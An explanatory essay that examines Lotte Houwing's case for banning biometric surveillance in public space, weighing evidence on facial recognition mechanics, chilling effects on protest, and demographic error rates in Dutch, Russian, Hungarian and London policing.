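# Lotte Houwing's arguments against biometric surveillance in public space

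## What does Lotte Houwing argue against?

Lotte Houwing, a Dutch policy advisor trained in law and philosophy, argues that the law should keep biometric surveillance out of public places. Biometric surveillance is the automated use of measurements of people's bodies or behaviour to identify, follow, sort or judge them. One form is facial recognition, software that measures a face in an image and compares the result with faces already on file. Supermarkets, football stadiums and the police use facial recognition, according to *Biometric surveillance*, a position statement by Bits of Freedom, the Amsterdam digital rights organisation where Houwing works. She objects to biometric surveillance itself, and would object even if the software worked without bias.

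Houwing came to biometric surveillance from the study of secret services. According to about:intel, a European website on intelligence and surveillance, she has a background in philosophy and a research master's in law from the University of Groningen, which she finished cum laude with work on the Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017. At Bits of Freedom she has led the programme on government surveillance, and she won a complaint against the Dutch intelligence agencies over bulk datasets they had kept unlawfully. The same profile says she publishes on police technology when she finds time and is especially interested in the power relations between government institutions and people. Bits of Freedom's annual report, published in May 2026, lists her as policy advisor, and the organisation still named her among its staff late in 2026.

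### Her texts and talks

Houwing makes most of her argument in three texts. The earliest, Bits of Freedom's *We need to be bolder* (30 January 2020), grew out of a talk at PrivacyCamp, a yearly meeting of digital rights groups. It responds to organisations that were then calling for a moratorium, a temporary halt to the technology's use until stated conditions are met. Bits of Freedom published it unsigned and in the first person plural, but Houwing later cited it as her own.

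A few months later, Houwing (2020) reworked the material into *Stop the Creep of Biometric Surveillance Technology*, a four-page opinion for the *European Data Protection Law Review* that sets out four concerns and then compares a moratorium, new regulation and a ban. The fullest version is *Reclaim your Face and the Streets* (Houwing, 2022), a chapter in an open-access book about obeying and disobeying algorithms. It reuses whole passages from the two earlier texts and adds an account of what public space is for. It also draws on her shorter posts for Bits of Freedom, including one from 2019 about a street experiment in Eindhoven and one from 2021 about the European Commission's first draft of its AI law. The chapter ends with practical suggestions for disobedience, such as a guide to making small lights that stick to surveillance equipment so that people notice it.

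In July 2022, Houwing spoke at a hacker camp in the Netherlands. *Reclaiming our faces* (kantorkel, Houwing and e-punc, 2022) is about Clearview AI and PimEyes, two search engines that take a photograph of a face and return other pictures of the same person from the internet. According to Digitale Gesellschaft, her co-speakers came from that group and the Chaos Computer Club, both German. According to the talk's abstract, data protection authorities in several countries had long done nothing about complaints against the two companies.

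She has continued to speak about face search since. In Adessium Foundation's *With a single click, users can see every photo of the person*, an undated interview looking back on 2024, she describes a company that collects photographs from the internet and charges law enforcement agencies for access to them. She asked the company what data it held on her and found her own photos. She says one picture is enough to trace somebody's identity, so "anonymity in public spaces could disappear". The interview does not name the company, but the description fits Clearview AI, which the Dutch data protection authority fined 30.5 million euros in September 2024. According to Bits of Freedom's *Clearview* (2024), the organisation had sent the authority a tip about the company in April 2023.

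### How a watchlist system works

Much of Houwing's case depends on how biometric surveillance systems find a person. A watchlist is the set of stored faces that a system looks for in a crowd. In the opinion, Houwing gives the example of an operator who wants to keep everybody on a watchlist out of a particular place. The operator loads photographs of the people on the list, and the software converts each into a template, a row of numbers that describes the face.

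1. A camera films the entrance or the street.
2. Detection software marks every region of the image that contains a face. At this point it has no information about whose face it is.
3. A second program, usually a neural network, turns each detected face into a template of its own. Its developers have trained it so that two pictures of one person yield similar numbers and pictures of different people yield dissimilar ones.
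4. The software compares the new template with every template on the watchlist and calculates a similarity score for each pair.
5. It sets the highest score against a threshold that the operator chose beforehand. In symbols, if x is the passer-by's template, w₁ to wₙ are the templates on the list, s is the similarity score and t the threshold, the system reports a match when the largest of s(x, w₁), …, s(x, wₙ) is at least t.
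6. A match triggers an alert, typically with the two pictures side by side.
7. A police officer or guard looks at the pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

The fifth step turns a degree of likeness into a yes or a no. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #92 Eyes on the Watchers* (2025) summarises a session on police facial recognition at which civil liberties groups stressed that the technology is probabilistic and inherently produces errors. Lowering the threshold for a match produces more false matches, in which the system wrongly identifies a passer-by as someone on the watchlist, while raising it causes the system to miss more of the people who are wanted. Houwing makes a related point about risk scores in the chapter. She writes that a score of 0.7 still expresses doubt, but whoever acts on it has to treat it as a 1 or a 0, so the decision no longer reflects that doubt.

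Her larger point concerns steps two to four. The software has to measure a passer-by's face and compare it with the list to establish that the person is not on it. If 50,000 people walk through a station in a day and the police are looking for one of them, the system has to make a template of every face it can detect, including those of up to 49,999 people nobody is looking for. With 500 names on the list, it makes up to 25 million comparisons. Houwing therefore argues that a deployment may have a targeted purpose but never has a targeted effect. Shortening the list or restricting it to terrorism suspects changes who sets off an alert, but not how many people are scanned. Immediately deleting every template that matches nobody limits what anyone can do with the data later, but the scan has still taken place. These mechanics alone do not establish how much harm a scan does if it lasts a fraction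 of a second and leaves no record.

The first step doesn't need special equipment either. In 2019 Paula Hooyman was studying police use of facial recognition for Bits of Freedom. Her *Het ware gezicht van gezichtsherkenningstechnologie* ("The true face of facial recognition technology") treats it as a tool of mass surveillance (Hooyman, 2019). That December she described an experiment, which Houwing retells in the chapter. Staff of the organisation stood on Dam Square in Amsterdam, in view of a webcam that anyone can watch online. They downloaded the stream and ran it through a free trial of Rekognition, Amazon's image recognition service, which picked them out. The experiment involved only a few willing people and gives no error rate for a real crowd, but it supports Houwing's claim that somebody with modest technical skill can use an existing camera to identify people at no cost. People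 in the square would see no difference, because the change is in the software.

### Biometric data, identification and verification

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines biometric data in Article 4(14) as personal data that result from "specific technical processing", relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. The regulation gives facial images and fingerprint data as examples. Because the definition includes behaviour, a person's gait or handwriting can also qualify. Under the technical processing requirement, ordinary film of a crowd becomes biometric data when software extracts templates from it.

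The words "allow or confirm" cover two operations. Identification compares one face with many stored faces to find out who someone is, and the watchlist system above does this for each passer-by. Verification compares one face with one stored face to confirm a claimed identity, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Both use much the same technique, but in verification the stored face is normally one that the user put there. The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch public institute for research on technology and society, based its advice on this distinction in its March 2021 report *Beter beschermd tegen biometrie* ("Better protected against biometrics"). The report recommends a statutory ban on identifying people in public space with biometric data, and a permit requirement for justified cases of verification.

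A second distinction is between live use, in which the software scans people as they pass, and retrospective use, in which somebody searches recorded images afterwards. A Dutch minister answering questions in parliament about Clearview AI said that real-time facial recognition did not happen in the Netherlands. A few weeks later, according to Bits of Freedom, a second minister called that answer too broad and said only that nobody within the police had permission at the time to use real-time recognition in public spaces. Neither statement ruled out retrospective use, such as uploading a photograph to a search engine.

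Houwing's point about scanning every passer-by applies most directly to live use. When an officer uploads a single photograph, the software measures only one face from the street, but it processes everyone on file. For Clearview AI, that meant the people in three billion images taken from the internet, according to her chapter. The Dutch criminal database held 1.4 million people in 2020, which she calculates is one in twelve citizens. Retrospective use comes closer to live use when police search hours of footage from a square for one suspect, because the software must then measure everyone who crossed the square.

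### The scope of her claim

Houwing wants to ban more than facial recognition, but not all biometrics. The opinion singles out face surveillance in public spaces as the worrying use, then extends the concern to every technology that can serve the same end. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (2025) lists voice, iris and gait among the features that can be used to pick individuals out of a crowd. Houwing also counts emotion recognition, software that infers feelings from facial movements. She concedes that it may not aim to identify anyone, but includes it because it too converts a person's body into numbers by technical means and yields personal data. Her usage is broader than the GDPR's definition of biometric data, which requires that the data can single a person out, so an argument that rests on the legal category does not automatically apply to emotion recognition.

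Her claim extends beyond the state. Her examples include church leaders who use a security camera to register attendance, and she says the technology's slow introduction benefits both governments that want control and companies looking for a market. She writes of publicly accessible spaces and admits that the law does not define public space well. She relies instead on a feature she thinks everyone accepts, which is that people cannot take part in society without entering public space.

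The proposed ban does not cover unlocking a phone with facial recognition. Houwing writes in the opinion that facial recognition may become more dangerous the better it works, but not when it gives people access to their phones. Her position on other forms of verification is less clear. An airport gate compares a traveller's face with a single passport photo, but it stands in a place that many people cannot avoid, and she states no general rule for such cases. She comes closest in a postscript to the opinion, written during the coronavirus pandemic, where she warns against biometric immunity passports because they would divide people into those who may enter and those who may not. The ban also does not cover surveillance that uses no biometric data, although she criticises it. Her main example is the Eindhoven project, which measured noise, beer sales and wifi signals in a street of bars.

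Her claim is close to the position of the groups around her, though the wording differs. Bits of Freedom holds that current privacy law already prohibits biometric surveillance in public space and that the authorities should enforce it. In April 2023 it and the Dutch section of Amnesty International wrote to members of parliament, asking them to stop police experiments with facial recognition and with the online surveillance of citizens (Amnesty International, 2023). Bits of Freedom also belongs to Reclaim Your Face, a European coalition of more than 40 organisations for which Houwing seeks support in her chapter. The coalition's main instrument was a European citizens' initiative, through which a million EU citizens can ask the European Commission to propose a law. The European Commission (2021) registered the initiative on 7 January 2021. Its stated aim is a permanent end to "indiscriminate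 and arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometric data" that can lead to mass surveillance, while Houwing opposes all biometric surveillance in publicly accessible places. If she is right that a system which scans a crowd is always indiscriminate, the two demands largely coincide, but someone who thinks a short watchlist makes the scan targeted could support the initiative without accepting Houwing's demand.

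The organisers began collecting signatures on 17 February 2021. According to EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together for a future* (2021), they needed a million, from at least seven countries. The initiative fell short and closed on 1 August 2022 (Reclaim Your Face, *Privacy Policy*). In Germany, where more than 16 organisations took part, Reclaim Your Face counted almost 30,000 signatures, about 3 per cent of the total required across the Union.

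### The argument in outline

Houwing first argues that people cannot opt out of biometric surveillance in public space, because they cannot avoid the street or leave their faces at home. If any camera can identify them, they lose the anonymity that a crowd used to give, and some will stay away from protests because they expect to be identified. The systems also burden people unequally, because they sort people in societies that already treat some worse than others. Operators cannot limit these effects to suspects, since finding one person requires scanning everyone. She concludes that legislators should ban the practice outright, although she reads existing European law as already not permitting it.

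These concerns are independent of one another. Houwing writes that any one of them should be reason enough to limit facial recognition severely, and that together they make the harm of using it in public too great. Refuting one concern therefore weakens the case for a ban but does not refute the case for strict limits.

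## What do people lose when cameras can identify them in public?

### The street as a political place

In Houwing's fullest account of the harm, politics happens in streets and squares as well as in parliament. People there meet others they did not choose to meet, have to deal with their differences, argue about how to live together, and protest. If surveillance changes how people behave in public, the loss goes beyond each passer-by's privacy, because it affects a debate that people can only hold together.

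Houwing gives two examples of how the design of a city affects protest. In nineteenth-century Paris, Georges-Eugène Haussmann built broad boulevards that made it easier for the army to put down popular uprisings. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters aimed laser pointers at cameras and tore down poles that carried them. She adds that fighting back gets harder when the technology uses a person's own face against them. Both examples concern the power to break up or punish a protest, and neither shows people being deterred from joining one. Parisians rose up again in 1871, the year after Haussmann lost his post.

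Houwing draws on the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", which she takes from a paper on smart cities by Maša Galič and Marc Schuilenburg. It is more a political demand than a right enforceable in court. Part of it is centrality, which means that a city brings near-strangers together and leaves room for surprise. Lefebvre also defends a right to difference, which means that many ways of life can exist side by side, and appropriation, which means that inhabitants should shape public space according to their own needs.

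Houwing thinks biometric surveillance damages all of these, and she is most specific about difference. Whatever a system measures has an average, and behaviour far from that average can start to look suspicious, especially when the operator's job is to keep order. She mentions cameras in stations and airports that raise an alert when somebody walks an unusual route or leaves a bag behind. Someone who starts dancing in the street might also trigger an alert. People who know this may keep to the expected behaviour, and she asks whether we want surveillance to shape how we move and act.

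Appropriation supports her case less securely. Some residents want cameras because they feel unsafe at night, and if inhabitants' needs should shape a street, theirs count too. Houwing criticises city governments that buy technology before understanding the problem, but she does not discuss residents who ask for cameras. She could reply that a majority's wish for order still burdens people who look or act differently, but that reply relies on the right to difference, and appropriation adds nothing to it.

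### From what happens to who is there

Houwing argues that adding recognition software to the cameras that cities already had shifts the focus from the "what" to the "who". An ordinary camera records that a man in a red coat crossed the square at three o'clock. Recognition software can add his name, which leads to everything filed under it, such as a social media profile, a social security number or a police record. She describes people in a crowd watched this way as walking barcodes, each connected to a cabinet of files.

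One of Houwing's examples is FindFace, an app that searched for faces on VK, Russia's largest social network. The photographer Egor Tsvetkov tried it on strangers in the underground and, by her account, linked 70 per cent of the young people he encountered to their online presence. This was an art project, not a controlled test. It needed no police database because the app searched pictures that people had put online themselves for other reasons.

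The webcam test on Dam Square was more limited than Houwing's retelling suggests. In Bits of Freedom's *Amazon’s Rekognition shows its true colors* (2019), Paula Hooyman describes giving the software one photograph of herself and then walking into view of the public camera with a colleague named Lotte, presumably Houwing. The software reported a 90 per cent match for Hooyman, whose face measured only 20 by 26 pixels in the image, and correctly reported that the colleague was someone else. Hooyman tested only whether the software could match faces in a picture to one stored photograph, which is much easier than finding a stranger's name among millions. Her test did show that a distant, grainy image from a tourist webcam can be enough for a match. After the Dutch newspaper NRC covered the test, the webcam's owner took many of his live cameras offline and reduced the zoom on the square.

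Since passers-by cannot see the change, Houwing adds, they become more transparent while the operator becomes less so.

### Visible, but not identified

In *To be a face in the crowd*, the philosopher Shawn Kaplan (2023) separates seeing people from identifying them. Members of a crowd normally have what Kaplan calls obscurity, which means that others can observe where they are and what they do but cannot connect it with who they are. A traveller who tells a stranger her opinions but not her name has given up some privacy and kept her anonymity. The distinction offers a reason to object to cameras that identify people, even if passers-by and police officers may watch them. It fits Houwing's argument well, though Kaplan's account leads to a different policy.

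Kaplan concedes that nobody can claim obscurity at every moment, and that we can't complain if a neighbour recognises us in the street. But a network of cameras can link thousands of such observations to one name. Even if each is harmless, together they form a profile from which somebody can infer a person's habits, beliefs and weak spots. Kaplan expects such profiles to expose people to manipulation and to make them lose out on jobs, housing or insurance. A network can also list everybody who attended a rally or a religious service.

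Kaplan argues that imposing a risk of this kind is unjust unless it serves a justifying purpose, is necessary for that purpose, and is proportionate to the benefit. Collecting the data already creates the risk, so a promise not to misuse the data is not enough to make collecting it just.

The European Court of Human Rights restates a related distinction in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Watching a public place through a camera that records nothing does not in itself interfere with private life, which includes some of what people do with others in public. A systematic or permanent record may interfere with it, particularly if the record contains pictures of an identified person. Live recognition that deletes every non-match within a second fits neither description neatly, because it does more than watch passers-by but keeps no record of those it doesn't match.

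Houwing's anonymity argument is also hardest to apply to that kind of system, because someone whose face doesn't match the watchlist remains unidentified and, in Kaplan's sense, obscure. The argument is strongest against systems that store their scans or compare faces with a collection covering much of the population. It is weaker against a list of 200 fugitives, where Houwing has to argue instead that the system still measures everybody and that people on the street cannot know how long the list is. Kaplan would require a court warrant for targeted use, as with other targeted surveillance, which is much less restrictive than a ban.

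### No way to opt out

Houwing rejects the idea that a shop or city can get people's consent with a sign at the entrance, calling it the biggest fallacy about surveillance in public. Consent has to be informed, so people must know what data the operator collects, who uses it and under what conditions. Operators say little about this, and she finds it unrealistic to expect people to read signs in places they pass through every day. Consent also has to be free, so people must be able to refuse without suffering for it.

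Houwing argues that people cannot refuse biometric surveillance in public because they cannot avoid public space or their own bodies. A person can replace a stolen password or leave a phone in a drawer, but cannot do either with a face. Cameras can also capture a face from a distance without the person noticing. Kaplan likewise contrasts this surveillance with social media, which people can at least choose not to use.

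Covering the face offers only limited protection. Houwing notes that several countries forbid it in public, and when the pandemic forced an exception, researchers collected selfies of people in masks to train software. Protesters are worse off. Zalnieriute (2024) writes in *Power and Protest*, a chapter on facial recognition and political assembly, that they can wear a mask and risk arrest, after which the police may take their biometric data anyway, or go without one and risk having cameras collect it.

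The argument works well against a supermarket that relies on a sign at the door for consent. It is much weaker against the police, who seldom rely on consent for anything, including arrests and speed cameras. State surveillance is usually judged by whether it has a basis in law, is necessary and is proportionate. The United Nations human rights commissioner applied that test to facial recognition at protests in a 2020 report, which the judges quote in Glukhin. Russian law at the time required written consent for processing biometric data, but it had exceptions for the administration of justice and police search operations, among others, so the requirement gave a protester no protection against the police.

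Houwing can accept most of this, because she rejects consent as a defence of surveillance but does not claim that the police need consent. Her better argument against police surveillance is that the rule of law requires reasonable suspicion before the state uses intrusive powers on someone, and a scan covers people whom nobody suspects. This argument also faces counterexamples, since police in many countries may stop any driver for a breath test. But a breath test checks only one fact, and people who do not drive never have to take one. The inability to opt out of a scan is therefore still a reason to demand a much stronger justification from the police, though it does not show on its own that no justification would be good enough.

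### Do people stay away from protests?

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful acts, such as protesting, because they expect to be watched. Houwing states as a fact that surveillance in public space "prevents people from going to protests in the first place". She cites no source for this sentence, though she cites a newspaper report and a video for her descriptions of Hong Kong. Two years later, Zalnieriute still wrote that scholars had "theorised" about the effect. She lists cases from Hong Kong, Chile, India and the United States in which police used facial recognition on protesters, but these cases do not show how many people stayed at home.

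Some of the closest Dutch evidence concerns Extinction Rebellion, a climate group whose members repeatedly blocked the A12 motorway in The Hague in 2023. Researchers attended one of the group's training sessions and three blockades, and held 41 interviews with activists and police officers between June and December that year. After police arrested eight activists for sedition over their online activity, others deleted posts or closed their accounts. Younger activists in particular became reluctant to take leading roles. One said it had become harder to recruit friends, who worried about police violence and about being refused the certificate of good conduct that many Dutch jobs require.

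Some other activists decided instead to do everything in the open and welcomed police officers to their training sessions. After the arrests, a group placed a protest advertisement with more than 2,000 signatures in a national newspaper. The blockades don't seem to have shrunk either, since arrests rose from 1,579 in May to 2,400 on a single day in September.

Dutch police used no AI at these blockades, but activists suspected that drones and body cameras had facial recognition. The researchers concluded that the activists overestimated what the police could do. This fits Houwing's point that people cannot tell what a camera does. It also means that a ban would relieve the fear only if people believed the police obeyed it.

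The interviews are a limited test of her claim. The activists interviewed were already involved in the movement, so the interviews left out people whom surveillance had kept away altogether. There was no comparison group, and the activists were reacting to arrests and rumours of infiltration as much as to cameras. Amnesty International, a campaigning organisation that has also examined camera surveillance at Dutch protests, says that vague rules on what the police may do have a chilling effect, and wants a ban on facial recognition for identification. Its judgement does not make up for the lack of a comparison group.

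People's reports of their own caution are weaker evidence than their behaviour, which two studies of China examine. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest with police contracts for facial recognition. Police buy more of the software where unrest has just occurred, so a direct comparison of places would mislead. The researchers instead used weather that makes unrest more likely, which the police cannot influence. Such weather led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already built up more facial recognition capacity. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that the police software, rather than some general feature of richer or more modern places, explains the result.

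*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, separates the effect of cameras on protest from that of facial recognition software. It uses computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images, then compares their locations with 136,330 protests and with each city's purchases of facial recognition. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, most clearly where cameras were dense. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total. They reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and some of those protests may have moved slightly further away.

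This is good evidence for Houwing's claim that identification changes what a camera does, but weaker evidence for her claim about fear. The paper's explanation is that recognition lets the authorities find organisers and stop them before a protest grows, while visible cameras make people restrain themselves only nearby. When a protest never happens because the police got to its organisers first, that is a serious loss, but it is not a chilling effect. It is closer to the way Haussmann's boulevards helped the army put down uprisings. The effects would probably also differ in size in the Netherlands, where the police have far less freedom to detain organisers.

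### Glukhin and the lone protester

When a state does punish peaceful protest, identification can lead to arrest and a fine, as the Glukhin case shows. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel, which did not name him, and identified him in less than two days. A week after the protest they arrested him at an underground station. He said they told him the facial recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for not announcing his demonstration in advance.

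Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The Russian government did not deny that they had used it, and the European Court of Human Rights found his assumption reasonable. In July 2023 the court held that Russia had violated his rights to freedom of expression and private life. It called the technology highly intrusive and said that using it to identify and arrest peaceful protesters was "capable of having a chilling effect" on free expression and assembly.

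"Capable" is a legal assessment of what such policing could do, and the Court did not measure whether anybody had stayed at home. It asked for detailed rules and strong safeguards, which it said are even more necessary for live recognition, but it did not rule out the technology. Houwing's chapter appeared before the judgment, which confirms her account of the danger but does not go as far as the ban she concludes is needed.

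### Budapest Pride

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the police to ban Pride marches and to use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints (roughly 500 euros). Around 100,000 to 200,000 people were estimated to have marched in Budapest that June, more than at any earlier Pride in the city. This suggests that the fear of identification does not generally keep people at home.

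The turnout is hard to reconcile with Houwing's sentence as she wrote it, but it doesn't show that nobody stayed away. The ban gave people who had never been to a Pride march a reason to go, and the mayor of Budapest, Gergely Karácsony, helped to organise the march. The size of the crowd also protected its members, because no police force can easily fine 100,000 people. Glukhin, who protested alone, did not have that protection. People with more to lose, such as a teacher who has not come out at work, could have stayed at home without appearing in any count.

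Karácsony did face charges, but the authorities dropped them after a new government took office in May 2026 (Lavers, 2026, *Charges against Budapest mayor for organizing Pride march dropped*). That June, tens of thousands of people joined the march, which went ahead without restrictions (Lavers, 2026, *Tens of thousands participate in post-Orbán Budapest Pride march*). In October, parliament voted to cut the anti-LGBTQ+ provisions from the child protection law (Euronews, 2026, *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law*). The previous government had used that law to ban Pride events (Arcuri, 2026, *Hungary scraps Viktor Orban’s anti-LGBTQ+ laws*).

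If the counts are roughly comparable, fewer people marched once the threat had gone, which would mean that the threat brought out more people than it deterred in 2025. Studies of repression in general also disagree about whether it discourages protest or provokes more. Houwing's claim is easier to defend for people who protest alone or in small groups, or who have a job or residence permit to lose, than for the public as a whole.

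## Would an accurate and unbiased system answer her objection?

People with little protection have the most to fear from being identified. Houwing also argues in her 2020 opinion that facial recognition is "discriminatory by design", for two reasons. First, the software is less accurate for women, transgender and non-binary people and people of colour, so it is more likely to mistake them for someone else. Second, even flawless software would probably deepen existing inequalities, because people in an unequal society would use it to identify and profile others in order to treat them differently.

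Houwing gives the second reason more weight. She writes in the chapter that critics too often present bias as the main problem, and she contrasts technology that works equally well "on" everybody with technology that works equally well "for" everybody. Technology works equally well on everybody if its error rates are the same for every group, but whether it works equally well for everybody depends on who benefits and who bears the burden. Suppose a camera recognises Black and white passers-by equally well, but the police use it mostly in poor Black neighbourhoods to look for shoplifters. In her view, that camera does not work equally well for everybody, even though it is equally accurate on everybody. This is why she suspects that the technology may become more dangerous as it improves.

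### Her evidence for unequal errors

None of Houwing's examples measures how often a system falsely matches people to a watchlist. Joy Buolamwini's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested programs that classify a face as male or female. Houwing infers from it that the risk of a false flag is also unequal, but a program can get a woman's gender wrong and still tell her apart from every other woman on a list. Houwing also cites Proctorio, software that monitors students during online exams. A student found that its face detection model missed Black faces more than half the time. This shut people out of their exams, but on a street, a face that the software fails to detect cannot set off an alert. Her third example, Twitter's program for cropping pictures, did not identify anybody.

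Better evidence already existed when she wrote. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms from 99 vendors. According to ID Tech, a trade publication, searches of one face against many produced false matches more often for African American women than for other groups. Some algorithms were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. These results support her claim about the software of that time, though police forces may not buy the worst of the algorithms tested.

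Companies try to reduce such errors by training the software on more varied faces, and Houwing objects to how they do this too. She cites reports that contractors working for Google offered homeless people of colour five-dollar coupons for scans of their faces, and filmed some people without telling them. This is a good reason to condemn those contractors, but a company could instead recruit volunteers openly and pay them properly.

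### What British tests found

In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the live facial recognition system used by London's Metropolitan Police. When the police required a similarity score of at least 0.6 for a match, false matches were very rare and did not differ significantly by race, age or gender, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge University. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that at 0.58 and 0.56, false matches were more common and affected significantly more Black people than white or Asian people. The same software can therefore be fair or unfair in this respect, depending on the threshold the police choose.

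The NPL found a much larger disparity in the software that British forces used for retrospective searches of the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. It tested how often a search wrongly returned somebody when the person pictured was not in the database. At a lower setting, this happened in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. *Urgent clarity sought over racial bias in UK police facial recognition technology* gives the rate as 0.4 per cent for Black men and 9.9 per cent for Black women. The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias and would test it early in 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

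A system can also be better at finding wanted people from one group than from another. Researchers from Cambridge paid actors to walk past the live cameras of Essex Police, which use Corsight software. The system recognised only 50.7 per cent of the people on the watchlist, and was more likely to recognise men and Black participants, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. In a later NPL test, Corsight's software recognised 89 per cent of people overall, ranging from 86 per cent of white men to 94 per cent of Black men, but NPL judged the demographic differences not statistically significant. If the difference is real, the police are more likely to catch a Black man than a white man wanted for the same offence, even when the software misidentifies nobody.

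In the NPL's test of Corsight, a longer watchlist also produced more false matches, because each added face is another that a passer-by might happen to resemble. The rate rose from about one passer-by in 57,000 with 1,800 faces on the list to one in 5,700 with 18,000.

### The London figures

The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025 and made 962 arrests. The system produced ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each (Metropolitan Police, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*). More recent trials had similarly few errors. Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, produced one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by and led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026 (Metropolitan Police,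 *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*). A trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 people with one false match, but it cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests (Liang 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

The police say that 0.0003 per cent of all faces scanned produce a false alert. South West Londoner, a local news site, gives a rate of 0.56 per cent for 2025, down from 87.5 per cent in 2020. That figure must be the share of alerts that were wrong, and it implies roughly 2,000 alerts a year. Both rates are now low. The first matters to someone walking past, and the second to an officer deciding whether to believe an alert.

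Eight of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged were Black. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports the police's reply that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were Black and everyone had the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of ten false alerts would fall on Black people about 5 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent were Black, this would happen less than 0.2 per cent of the time. The watchlist may explain part of the imbalance. Facial recognition software tends to give higher similarity scores to strangers of the same sex and ethnic background, so a Black passer-by is more likely to be wrongly matched if the list includes many Black men.

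A false alert can lead to more than a five-minute stop. In February 2024, before the period the annual report covers, the system mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for his brother, who was on the watchlist. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* reports that officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. They held him for half an hour, although he had shown them identity documents. Thompson and the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the policy in court and lost in April 2026. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports that the judges called the risk of racial discrimination "no more than faintly asserted". That remark describes how little the claimants had argued the point and is not a finding that the system treats all groups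 alike.

Most of the people whom London police stop without result after a facial recognition alert have been correctly identified. In 2025 officers stopped 925 people after an alert and took no further action, according to Garbett's *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026). Zoë Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the police to stop using the technology. The force counted 12 false alerts that year (Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*), so the system had correctly recognised at least 913 of the 925. Some may have been sex offenders or stalkers whom officers stopped to check that they were obeying a court order, which is a legitimate reason to stop somebody. Still, software that made no errors would have spared at most 12 of the 925. Houwing is right that accuracy determines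 little about whom the police stop.

### A system without errors

An example with invented numbers shows what remains when the errors are gone. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, 90,000 from group A and 10,000 from group B. The system falsely matches 0.05 per cent of group A and 0.5 per cent of group B, both much higher rates than London's. Fifty people in the crowd are on the watchlist, 20 from A and 30 from B. The system finds all of them, and the police stop everyone who sets off an alert.

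| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passers-by | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| False alerts | 45 | 50 |
| Watchlisted people present | 20 | 30 |
| Stops with errors | 65 | 80 |
| Stops without errors | 20 | 30 |
| Stops without errors, per 10,000 people | 2.2 | 30 |

Group B makes up a tenth of the crowd but receives more than half of the false alerts. If an engineer removes every error, the police no longer stop 95 people who are on no list, more than half of them from group B. That is a large improvement for them, but the police still stop members of B about 13 times as often per head as members of A. The ratio was about 11 with the errors included, so the relative gap has widened slightly even though both groups are better off.

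Whether the remaining gap is unjust depends on how the police drew up the list. If all 50 people are wanted for serious violence, and the police applied the same standard of evidence to everyone, then the gap reflects who is wanted. Members of group B who are not on the list are no worse off than members of group A, and the arrests benefit people whom the wanted people might have hurt. If the police looked harder for offences in group B, the stops are unjust even though the software identified everyone correctly.

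### Who is on the list

A list can become unfair without anybody intending it. In 2022/23 police stopped and searched Black people 4.5 times as often as white people, according to South West Londoner, citing Home Office data. Suppose 2 per cent of people in each of two equally large groups carry illegal drugs, and the police search 100 people at random in one group and 450 in the other. They will find about two offenders in the first group and nine in the second. If the same share of the offenders found in each group later fails to appear in court, the second group will have 4.5 times as many people on a list of those wanted by the courts, although both groups behaved identically. This effect is weaker for crimes that victims report, such as rape, because the police do not find those suspects by searching people on the street.

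The choice of offences matters for the same reason. Houwing predicted that police would use the technology mostly for less serious crimes associated with poverty. According to Garbett, the most common reason for an arrest in London was some form of theft, including burglary and handling stolen goods, followed by breach of a court order or similar condition. The police emphasise that more than a quarter of arrests involved violence against women and girls. Together, these findings only partly fit her prediction. She does not discuss what those women and girls gain, although any judgement about whether a system works "for" everybody has to include them.

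Police also choose where to put the cameras. In 2025, 145 of 231 deployments in London were in wards where the white share of residents was below the city's average. Garbett takes this as a sign of bias. The police say they choose places with high or rising crime. The people who walk through a ward also often don't live there, especially in Westminster, which has had the most deployments. The count is a reason to ask the police for their assessments, but it can't show whether they chose these places out of prejudice or in response to crime.

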